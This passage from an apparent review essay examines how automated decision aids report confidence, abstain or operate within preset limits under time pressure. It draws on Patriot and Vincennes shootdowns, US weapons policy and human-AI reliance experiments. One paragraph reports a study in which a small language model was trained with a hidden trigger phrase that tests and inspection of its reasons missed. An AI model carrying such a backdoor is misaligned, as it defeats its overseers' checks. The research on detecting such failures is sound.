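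Neither study put people under the pressure of a one-minute decision, and a heat map is very different from the Patriot message "codes not loaded". The clinicians had to work out for themselves that the highlighted area was irrelevant, while the Patriot crew could understand that the codes were not loaded without knowing how the classifier worked.

An evidence display for a learned model should therefore take its facts from the sensors and equipment checks, and keep any explanation written by the model separate. Engineers can also test what the output depends on. If they rerun a classifier without the IFF input and "missile" becomes "aircraft", the display can show that the label depends on the missing reply. This test doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own output, but it can still mislead, because removing an input may change the output for reasons other than the lost information,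 as Kim and colleagues found.

### The time it takes to read

Critics of evidence displays say that operators have no time to weigh the evidence. The TADMUS trial partly supports them. Its designers put the evidence module in the half of the screen meant for slower analysis, and the officers found mostly textual modules harder to use. Reading a full list of 18 cues at one second each would take 18 seconds, which is most of the time between the first wrong altitude report on the Vincennes and the order to fire.

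But the display could show only a conflict that might reverse the decision and keep the full list for anyone with time to open it. Researchers found that one important cue can change an officer's rating, which suggests that a single line might be enough, though they did not test such a line under extreme time pressure.

To choose the line, a system could first recalculate the odds with each piece of evidence left out in turn. In the earlier example, leaving out the missing reply gives 1/10 × 6, or 0.6 to 1 (38%), and leaving out the flight path gives 1/10 × 16, or 1.6 to 1 (62%). Both fall below the 90% threshold, so the decision depends on both clues. The system would then look for a known reason to doubt either clue. The battery had not loaded all its codes, which is a reason to doubt the missing reply, so the system would show that conflict.

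Showing only one doubt, selected by the software, makes the evidence quick to read, but the operator may assume that there are no others. This approach also works only for faults that the equipment can check for. Aboard the Vincennes, the system would have had to compare the position of the range gate with that of the airliner, and someone would have had to recognise the need for that comparison before the ship sailed.

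## The case for setting limits before the emergency

Advocates of prior limits want developers and commanders to decide before the ship sails which faults the equipment should check for, where crews may rely on a system, which functions to switch off under which conditions, and what the crew should do when the system fails. In an emergency, the operator would then only have to recognise which condition applies.

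One reason to set limits beforehand is that operators may have too little time to consider a warning during the emergency. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who investigated the 2003 shootdowns for the Army, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). If his figure is right, the 20-word message proposed earlier would have taken half the available time to read, and the crew could not have radioed anyone about it.

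Limits should also be set before the emergency because a model's confidence is least informative when it is working outside its operating envelope. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested software that judged speakers' sentiment from their words and, separately, from their voices and faces. When the researchers degraded the words, weighting each source by its confidence gave a 51% error rate, the same as simple averaging, because the damaged source still produced confident answers. Basing the weights mainly on how far each source's data had drifted from its original test conditions cut the error to 43%, which matched the better source alone. That method requires someone to record normal conditions beforehand.

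Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that good test results cannot rule out some failures. Suppose a radar classifier receives a flag that is 1 when the backup radar is running and 0 otherwise, and the flag was 0 in every test. Model A ignores the flag, while Model B adds 8 times the flag's value to its "missile" score. Since 8 × 0 = 0, the two models have the same answers, accuracy and calibration in every test. Once the backup radar comes on, Model B may label everything a missile. When the researchers activated a hidden dependence like this in a simulation, accuracy fell from 82% to 41%.

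They conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires inspecting how it reaches its answers. A written limit can offer some protection without that inspection. The limit "never tested with the backup radar" applies to both models, and it gives crews who know about it a reason to distrust either one when that radar starts.

### Hawley's lessons from Patriot

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires at a target only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system to explain how crews came to depend on the automatic mode.

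Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft that it can easily misidentify. Early studies in which Hawley took part found its algorithms too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s.

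The Army began with a sensible limit and later abandoned it. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched Patriot to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was pleased with Patriot after the war and kept using the mode. It also cut the crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

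Hawley has an obvious interest in that verdict, but other evidence supports him. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. As Hawley recounts, developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The developers had assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

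People are poorly suited to watching a machine that is nearly always right, noticing the rare error and taking over at once. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who only monitor a system also lose track of the wider situation, so they are slower to spot and correct faults. Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system, and admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for the job.

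He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In the earlier example, Patriot raised about 4 false alarms alongside 9 real missiles. A crew that approves every alert will fire on all 4 friendly aircraft, as the computer would have done alone. A crew that rejects half the alerts at random will, on average, spare 2 aircraft but let 4.5 missiles through. The crew improves the result only if it can tell false alarms from real missiles, and a test could measure how often it does.

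Hawley says that using such systems prudently requires users to accept that the system makes mistakes, and to build trust through experience of the particular situations in which it works. The Army did the opposite when it taught crews to trust Patriot without question.

Crews also need expertise, which they get from practising on hard cases. Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of drills with a known right answer. Hawley observes that this made the crews brittle in the same way as the software, since neither could handle unexpected situations. His *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) adds that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system often moves them on sooner.

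Hawley's last requirement is that developers revise prototypes according to what expert users find. Like Ding, he objects to the military's fixed sequence from specification to delivery. He adds that revising prototypes matters for operating limits in particular, because specialists can predict what kinds of error people will make with a machine much better than they can predict when. Specialists are also better at finding ways to prevent those errors once a prototype exists.

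### Turning a known limit into a procedure

A written operating envelope is useful in an emergency only if the operator can check its conditions quickly. For the ECG software, it might read: "Adults only. No pacemaker. Tracing less than five minutes old. Name matches patient." A paramedic can check these in a few seconds. The condition "patients similar to those in the validation study" may be more accurate, but a paramedic couldn't apply it in an ambulance.

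Some conditions don't need the operator's attention. The device can check the age of the tracing and withhold its interpretation if the tracing is too old. Engineers call this a lockout. It is a form of abstention, but it depends on a clock, so it still works when the model is wrong.

After the war, Patriot acquired a lockout called Weapon Safe. Crews had been putting their launchers on standby to stop the system from firing automatically. Weapon Safe instead requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal describes it as having the same effect as standby without the drawback. It also reports that crews needed further training because the new controls changed how they used the system.

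Rehearsal prepares people for failures that a lockout cannot prevent. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The gap in the Air France co-pilots' training for unreliable airspeed shows that the details of a rehearsal matter.

Soldiers can complete their training without reaching the intended level of performance. Hawley saw this happen as a unit prepared for a 2006 test of new Patriot software, written partly to correct the problems of 2003. The unit completed its scheduled sessions but fell short of that level, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 kept recurring in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. This gap is a competence limit of the crew and the equipment together.

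### Measuring an envelope

For a learned model, developers have to find the boundary by experiment. Shakhovska and colleagues define a "competence envelope" as the set of conditions under which two measurements both stay within limits: how often the model's conformal lists contain the right answer, and how far the model's reliance on different features has moved from a reference pattern.

Researchers trained a simple classifier on messages posted in January 2026 by Telegram channels that report on war, to predict which messages people would forward most. The classifier produced lists of possible answers, designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. They contained it 93% of the time on the January messages, but only 82% of the time by May, as the news changed. The share of answers that were confident but wrong rose from 2% to 9%.

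A shortage of training data caused a different problem, which checking the answers alone would have missed. With only 300 training messages, the lists still contained the right answer 91% of the time, but the features the model relied on had shifted well beyond the researchers' limit.

When a model is in use, nobody yet knows which of its answers are right, so the researchers also built a monitor that doesn't need that information. It combines input drift, feature shift and the model's uncertainty. On Reddit posts about climate, its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error rate over time, though this was calculated from at most seven yearly figures. On Telegram, the correlation was 0.60.

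According to the paper's summary, using the monitor to decide when to abstain cut error by 28%. That figure matches the Reddit result, where error fell from 32% to 23% when the system answered only the half of cases that the monitor rated safest. A system that leaves half its cases unanswered and is still wrong on nearly a quarter of the rest is far from ready for use in an ambulance.

The experiment closest to an emergency covered 17 war-damaged bridges near Kyiv. A simple rule based on satellite radar classed ten of them as damaged. The researchers then graded the quality of the data from before the fighting and referred two of the ten to an engineer because those data were unreliable. This shows how such a rule would sort cases, but 17 bridges are too few to show how often it would be right. These experiments used existing data, and none measured whether an operator under time pressure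 made better decisions.

### A shutdown that does not depend on the model

Another approach is to accept that the model may be wrong and limit the consequences of its mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this approach to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air, and a leak in a closed compartment can develop within seconds.

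Their design keeps two systems apart:

- A conventional emergency shutdown, with no AI in it, closes the valves automatically when the sensors detect hydrogen above the flammable limit.
- An AI forecast estimates the size of the leak during its first 10 seconds, then shows operators where the gas is likely to spread and how uncertain the forecast is. It can recommend more ventilation or slower refuelling, but only a person can order either.

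If the forecast is wrong, operators may take an unnecessary precaution or miss the chance to avoid a costly shutdown, but the valves still close. The design checks the model's inputs with an input guard, a set of rules written by an expert to catch missing values and sensors stuck on one reading. A separate monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. But the two systems share sensors, so a faulty sensor could mislead both.

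Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on four experiments kept out of training, all run in a channel 5.8 metres long rather than on a ship. The ranges meant to contain 95% of the readings contained 99%, so they were cautious, but they were nearly 13 percentage points wide on average, more than three times the flammable limit. When the system had to estimate the leak rate, as it would on a ship, its forecasts were off by 2.5 percentage points on average. A compartment forecast to contain 3% hydrogen could therefore easily be flammable already.

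These errors are a good argument for the separate shutdown. They also suggest that the forecast would often be too vague to help an operator near the limit. For that situation, the researchers recommend taking the precaution when uncertainty is high. Operators can learn this rule before a leak and apply it without working out probabilities. The reported tests covered the forecasting models, while the guard, the monitor and the advisory display are still proposals.

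### What US weapons policy requires

The US Department of Defense has written some of these ideas into policy. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that can select or engage targets with some independence, calls for realistic testing and for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. AI functions must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the military must test them within those uses.

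Several of the directive's provisions address failures seen in the shootdowns. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" before the F/A-18 was hit needed that information. The directive also requires "transparent feedback on system status", which could cover missing IFF codes or a failing data link, though designers are left to decide what counts.

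Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environments differ substantially from those they approved. The approved uses thus form a kind of operating envelope, with a procedure for changing it.

But the directive exempts supervised systems from the additional review if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. This exemption appears to cover Patriot and Aegis, the kind of weapon that produced the errors described earlier. Such systems still have to go through the ordinary approval process and meet the directive's other requirements.

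The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include software that only recommends targets. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 worried about such software, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Hawley had made the same complaint about earlier rules requiring "positive human control" of air defences. In his experience, officials considered those rules satisfied whenever somebody was sitting at the console.

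Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested at the hearing that policymakers should pay less attention to how autonomous a system is and more to what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. A written envelope could answer the first question before the system is deployed.

### Surprises and rules that misfire

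An envelope lists only the conditions its writers thought of. Someone writing limits for the Vincennes would probably not have included "the range gate is still over the airfield". Shakhovska and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a small language model to respond to a hidden trigger phrase. The trigger worked almost every time, but checking the model's answers and inspecting its reasons did not reveal it, because the test messages did not contain the phrase.

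Defenders of prior limits can reply that an envelope should list what is allowed and treat everything else as outside it. A crew would then not have to foresee how the backup radar affects the classifier, because they would rule the classifier out if it had never been tested with that radar. This protects against unfamiliar conditions that the crew or the equipment can detect, but not against a fault that leaves every listed condition apparently satisfied. A list that is too strict will also disable the system when people need it.

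A rule can also fail because of how it interacts with the rest of the system. Commanders adopted the standby rule after the Tornado was lost, apparently to get a second look at each target. Hawley writes that the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" before the F/A-18 was hit either did not know that they would then fire automatically or forgot it under pressure. The rule's aim was sensible, but the control used to carry it out had another function. Weapon Safe is better because the operator's consent applies to the engagement itself. Rehearsing the standby rule with a false track might have exposed the problem before an aircraft was at risk.

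The next rule went too far in the other direction. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because operators who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once. The earlier base-rate calculation supports him, since a "missile" label that is usually wrong when real missiles are rare can be nearly always right in a mass attack. Whether using the mode is reckless or necessary can therefore change from one week to the next.

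A good limit would therefore change with the threat. A headquarters could keep the automatic mode locked and unlock it when warned of a mass launch, using information that a single battery lacks. But the battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only through a neighbour's radio, so its crew would also have needed a rule for what to do if no message came.

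## Can an operator use a confidence report in seconds?

Advocates of graded confidence and of evidence displays think operators can read a report on the machine's reliability and act on it in time. Advocates of abstention and of prior limits doubt this and would rather restrict what the machine does. Many experiments are relevant to the dispute, but few combine trained operators, a confidence display and a short deadline.

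The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the aid, or how sure they say they are of a decision made with its help. Reliance is how often they follow its recommendations. Joint accuracy is how often the person and the aid together reach the right decision.

Suppose an aid that tells missiles from aircraft is right 80% of the time, and an operator accepts 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so joint accuracy is

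0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

If a warning makes the operator accept only 70% of all answers, trust and reliance fall, but accuracy also falls, to 62%. If the operator instead still accepts 90% of the right answers but only 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 82%, which is better than the aid alone. With this aid, a warning improves accuracy only if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers by more than four times as much as it reduces acceptance of right ones.

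### Pilots and icing

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the experiment most favourable to graded confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a display that showed both the current confidence and how it had changed over time.

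The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. Improvement on all three outcomes is unusual in this research.

The evidence about wrong advice is less direct. More reversals suggest that pilots recovered better from a bad first response, but they do not prove that pilots followed bad advice less often, because a first response can also fail when a pilot ignores good advice. The pilots could recover because they could tell from the aircraft's behaviour that something was wrong while there was still time to change their response. A crew that has launched a missile cannot do this, so the result is a better guide to actions that people can undo.

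An earlier icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared three groups of nine pilots. One group had no aid, one had a status display, which describes the condition, and one had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Pilots handled the ice better with accurate information from either display. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter's team concluded that status displays may be preferable unless an aid is perfectly reliable.

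That conclusion favours showing evidence, but whether a display works as evidence or as a command depends on the rules for using it. Patriot's missile symbol only described an object, but under the crew's rules for firing it may have worked much like a command.

### How a deadline changes reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an adequate one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a short reason but no confidence level.

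In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had a timer showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. It turned red when the time was up, but they could still answer. Over-reliance in the table is the share of wrong or merely adequate recommendations that people followed. An adequate medicine earned half marks for accuracy.

| Help given | Accuracy, no timer / timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer / timer | Over-reliance, no timer / timer |
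|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | not applicable |
| AI's answer shown first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When the AI's answer came first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points, but accuracy with the AI fell by only 3 points. Accuracy without it fell by 15, so the AI's benefit grew from 11 points to 23. People who lack the time to work out an answer themselves have good reason to rely more on an AI, so a rise in over-reliance does not by itself show that they are deciding badly.

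Over-reliance matters a great deal when one of the machine's errors would be a disaster. In a timed test, asking people to answer before seeing the machine's answer cut over-reliance from 59% to 44% but added 14 seconds per puzzle. A paramedic with a minute might accept that delay, but a Patriot crew with ten seconds could not.

Individuals were also fairly consistent in how much they over-relied on the AI, and Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under the timer, answering first raised the accuracy of people who over-relied heavily from 55% to 70% but brought no such gain for the others, so one display may not suit every member of a crew.

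The effect of time pressure also depends on the stage of the decision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a problem before answering from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of giving them less time for the first look varied by task.

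Hurried people therefore do not always defer to the machine. They may adopt its answer if they see it before forming a view, but they may not have time to change a view they already hold. A low confidence figure would have run into this second problem if it had reached the Vincennes's officers after they had settled on an F-14. It would probably have helped more if shown with the first identification.

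Higher stakes do not reliably make people better at judging AI advice either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on the AI's advice, yet they used the advice less well. Time pressure made people rely more on the advice and use it less appropriately, and their accuracy fell.

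These experiments varied the time limit but did not vary a confidence display. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval game with both a time limit and a confidence display. Once a minute, players had 30 seconds to divide aircraft between attack and defence, with advice from two AI agents. Half of the 26 players saw each agent's confidence. The reported analysis pools both halves to study how players reacted to losses, so it does not show whether the confidence figures helped.

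The figures also had a flaw that a real display could share. They were based on how likely an agent's trained policy was to choose the recommended action, which can differ from how likely that action was to be best. The agents' usual advice on defence was poor, but after a defeat, players often changed the timing of their attacks when changing their defence would have helped more. Operators who learn how far to trust a machine from delayed results may likewise blame the wrong part of it.

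### Short messages in a 17-second task

People can understand a very short message under severe time pressure if they already know what it refers to. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 online participants watch 24 changing numbers that described four simulated drones. Three or four problems arose in each 17-second scene, and participants had to click on the numbers involved. A briefing beforehand covered either most of the problems or only a few.

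A voice assistant helped them. For one group, it named each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", until its speaking time ran out. For the other group, it left out what the briefing had already covered, so it might say only "battery low", and used the time saved to report problems participants did not expect.

Participants found a correct number after 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full ones, but they were about half a second faster with the shortened alerts. The group with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8% of all problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. The advantage was clear only when the briefing had covered few of the problems, in which case the groups caught 86.0% and 74.5%.

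This result is encouraging for the single line of evidence that a Patriot display might show, such as "Mode 1 not checked". That line takes about a second to read, and a crew trained to know what missing codes imply could act on it. However, the assistant's alerts were always true, so participants never had to decide whether to doubt them. The assistant also had exact information about what each briefing contained, whereas a real system would have to estimate what its operator knew. Finally, the assistants mentioned different problems, so the gain cannot be attributed to brevity alone.

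Participants with the adaptive assistant did not describe the scene more accurately afterwards. Das and colleagues suggest that people may have held beliefs only long enough to act on them. That could be a weakness in a handover, where the person has to keep track of the situation after the first response.

### Doubt that does not improve decisions

Recent experiments outside emergencies give further reason to measure accuracy separately. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI was unsure. It also reviews work in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. This resembles the example in which the operator's accuracy fell to 62%,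 although that loss was assumed.

The way an AI shows its doubt also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words, marks on the relations an answer asserted, and a single rating for the whole answer. Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them find its errors. The other two forms made people less sure of their own final answers. When the marks were on relations, people also followed fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they treated the AI's account of its doubts as a substitute for checking. Crews who see a single line of doubt on a display may do the same.

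Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had seen the AI's answer were right 49.8% of the time. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and would have done much better by accepting every answer. Adding explanations raised their confidence, but their accuracy was 48.8%. By contrast, explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) made people follow the AI more, but much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong.

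Some measured effects on stated confidence are also very small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but by less than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. A shift that small is weak evidence of whether someone would hold fire.

### How readers judge a language model's answer

Most readers can judge a language model's confidence only from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that confidence fails to reach readers. They calculated the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers. Across two experiments, 301 online participants read the models' answers and estimated the chance that each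 was right.

The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants who read the standard explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in a bare "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A". But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57). One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words, which take nearly half a minute to read at four words a second, while the bare statements had nine. For an operator in a hurry, reading the extra text would use up the time available and raise confidence without improving judgment.

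Readers' confidence did rise as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But participants' decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better, so a truthful warning helped them recognize a doubtful answer but not find a better one.

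A warning is more useful to an operator who can check another instrument or call a colleague, provided there is time to do so and the warning includes that next step.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

Trials of conformal prediction, which lists several possible answers in place of one, have given mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 online participants to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of name in sentences. Participants were also randomly assigned to receive no help, a list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

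People were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the fixed ones in all three tasks. On emotions, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with the conformal lists and 55.4% with the fixed ones. The gain was largest when the conformal list had a single entry, which showed people that the model was sure. People also chose from the conformal lists about as often as the stated guarantee warranted.

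Help did not consistently make people faster. Average responses were fastest with the conformal lists in two tasks, but people judging emotions were fastest with no help. Participants had no deadline for answering, though the photographs appeared for only 0.22 seconds. The lists helped people, but in two of the three tasks the model's first choice alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. For emotions, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time.

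Lists become less useful as the number of possible answers grows. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested 600 people on photographs with 1,000 possible labels. On ordinary images, accuracy with conformal lists was equal to or lower than with the model's top answer or top ten. The lists had some advantage on images with added blur, snow or frost, where the model's usual confidence figures were less reliable.

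That advantage matters because operators most need a warning under unfamiliar conditions. But even on ordinary images, about one in twenty of the model's lists contained more than 100 labels. Nobody could read such a list in ten seconds, so a system would do better to withhold it and display the reason.

Letting people choose labels outside the list can also reduce accuracy. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports on 194,407 image labels collected from 2,751 people. Some had to choose from the list, while others were encouraged to do so but could pick any label. Those restricted to the list were more accurate, which supports the case for restricting the operator as well as the machine.

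Requiring weapons operators to choose from the system's list of likely answers would be risky. If the list omits the right answer, the operator is certain to be wrong. And when there are only two possible answers, a list containing only "missile" leaves the operator nothing to decide, so the system is fully automatic whenever it is confident. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), which compares strategies for using such lists, advises against drawing general conclusions about the best method from any single experiment.

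### From volunteers to trained crews

Time pressure can affect trained people as well as volunteers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology professionals gave an AI's advice more weight under time pressure. The average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely. The change was in the same direction as in the alien puzzles, but it was smaller and on a different measure. Swaroop and colleagues say it is unknown whether experts and volunteers behave alike under time pressure.

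Training should make a confidence report more useful in one respect, because trained operators have other things to rely on when they doubt the system. An instructor pilot can feel how the aircraft responds and knows other procedures to try, and the naval officers in the TADMUS trials had their skills and other displays. The readers of GPT-3.5's answers had little to fall back on.

Real failures are rare, which makes it harder for operators to use warnings well. In the alien puzzles, two recommendations in five were wrong or merely adequate, so volunteers were constantly reminded to check. If an aid is right 99% of the time on a two-way choice, a warning improves accuracy only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than 99 times as much as the rate for right ones. Even a little misplaced doubt would cancel the benefit, unless accepting a wrong answer did much more harm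 than rejecting a right one.

Operators can also have less attention to spare when the danger is greater. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who handles weapons, tracks nearby vessels and, in their proposed design, also watches for cyberattacks. The technician is busiest near the surface with many vessels nearby, which is also when an intrusion could do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the crew's workload from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and holding back minor notices when the workload is high. Nobody has yet shown that these data predict how well the crew reviews a warning.

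An online experiment with a timer and a bonus of a few dollars cannot reproduce that link between danger and distraction, or the fear of losing a ship. The volunteers' results are good evidence that trust, reliance and accuracy do not always rise and fall together, but much weaker evidence of how large any effect would be in a crew under attack.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive trial would use trained operators in a realistic simulator and give every group the same classifier with the same errors. One group would see only the answer. The others would each see one alternative, which could be a graded confidence level, a refusal with a handover, one line of evidence with its main gap, or an answer subject to limits that the operators had learned beforehand and that the equipment enforced where it could.

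The deadlines should match estimates of the time real operators have, such as the British inquiry's one minute for the Patriot crew or Hawley's ten seconds. Even shorter deadlines are practical. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave participants acting as drone operators either 15 or 4 seconds. Failures should be rare, perhaps one case in a hundred, and include ambiguous cases, unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs that leave the classifier confident. The researchers would record stated trust, reliance on right and wrong answers, and final decisions, including real threats that crews let through.

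Such a trial would need many people. An operator's first encounter with a failure is the most informative, because afterwards they will be watching for another. Suppose 60% of operators follow a wrong answer with the bare display and 40% do so with a better one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² = 94 operators.

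A trial with five groups at two deadlines would need about 940 operators, compared with the 30 pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment. It would need more to get separate results for each kind of failure. Armed forces or airlines could spread the trial over several years by adding one failure to each operator's routine simulator training.

If showing a confidence figure reduced wrong decisions when operators had a minute to decide but not when they had ten seconds, designers could show it to paramedics and rely on limits set in advance for missile crews. If the figure didn't reduce wrong decisions at either deadline when the input was faulty, the money would be better spent on checking the input.

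## What do frequent warnings and refusals cost?

Hospital records can show what happens when a machine warns the same people thousands of times a year, which hour-long experiments cannot. Researchers have been counting the alerts from prescribing software, and doctors' responses to them, since at least 2000. Most of these alerts question a doctor's order or flag a patient at risk, so they are not self-assessments. But they compete for a busy person's attention as a self-assessment would, and many are wrong or irrelevant.

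### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

At the University of Michigan, the Epic sepsis model flagged 6,971 (18%) of 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of its flags were right, figures that *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also cites. Of the 843 patients it flagged correctly, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 38 patients (6,971 / 183) for each one whose treatment an alert might have improved.

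Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model.

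False alarms are hard to avoid when a condition is rare, but their number also depends on how often the model wrongly flags patients who don't have it. Per 10,000 patients, the new model flagged about 246 correctly and 1,630 wrongly at Michigan, and about 108 correctly and 390 wrongly at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Sepsis was more than twice as common among the Michigan patients, which should have made a flag there more likely to be correct. It was less likely to be correct because the model wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis at Michigan and only 4% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that specialist centres such as Michigan have more complex patients, whose sepsis is harder to predict.

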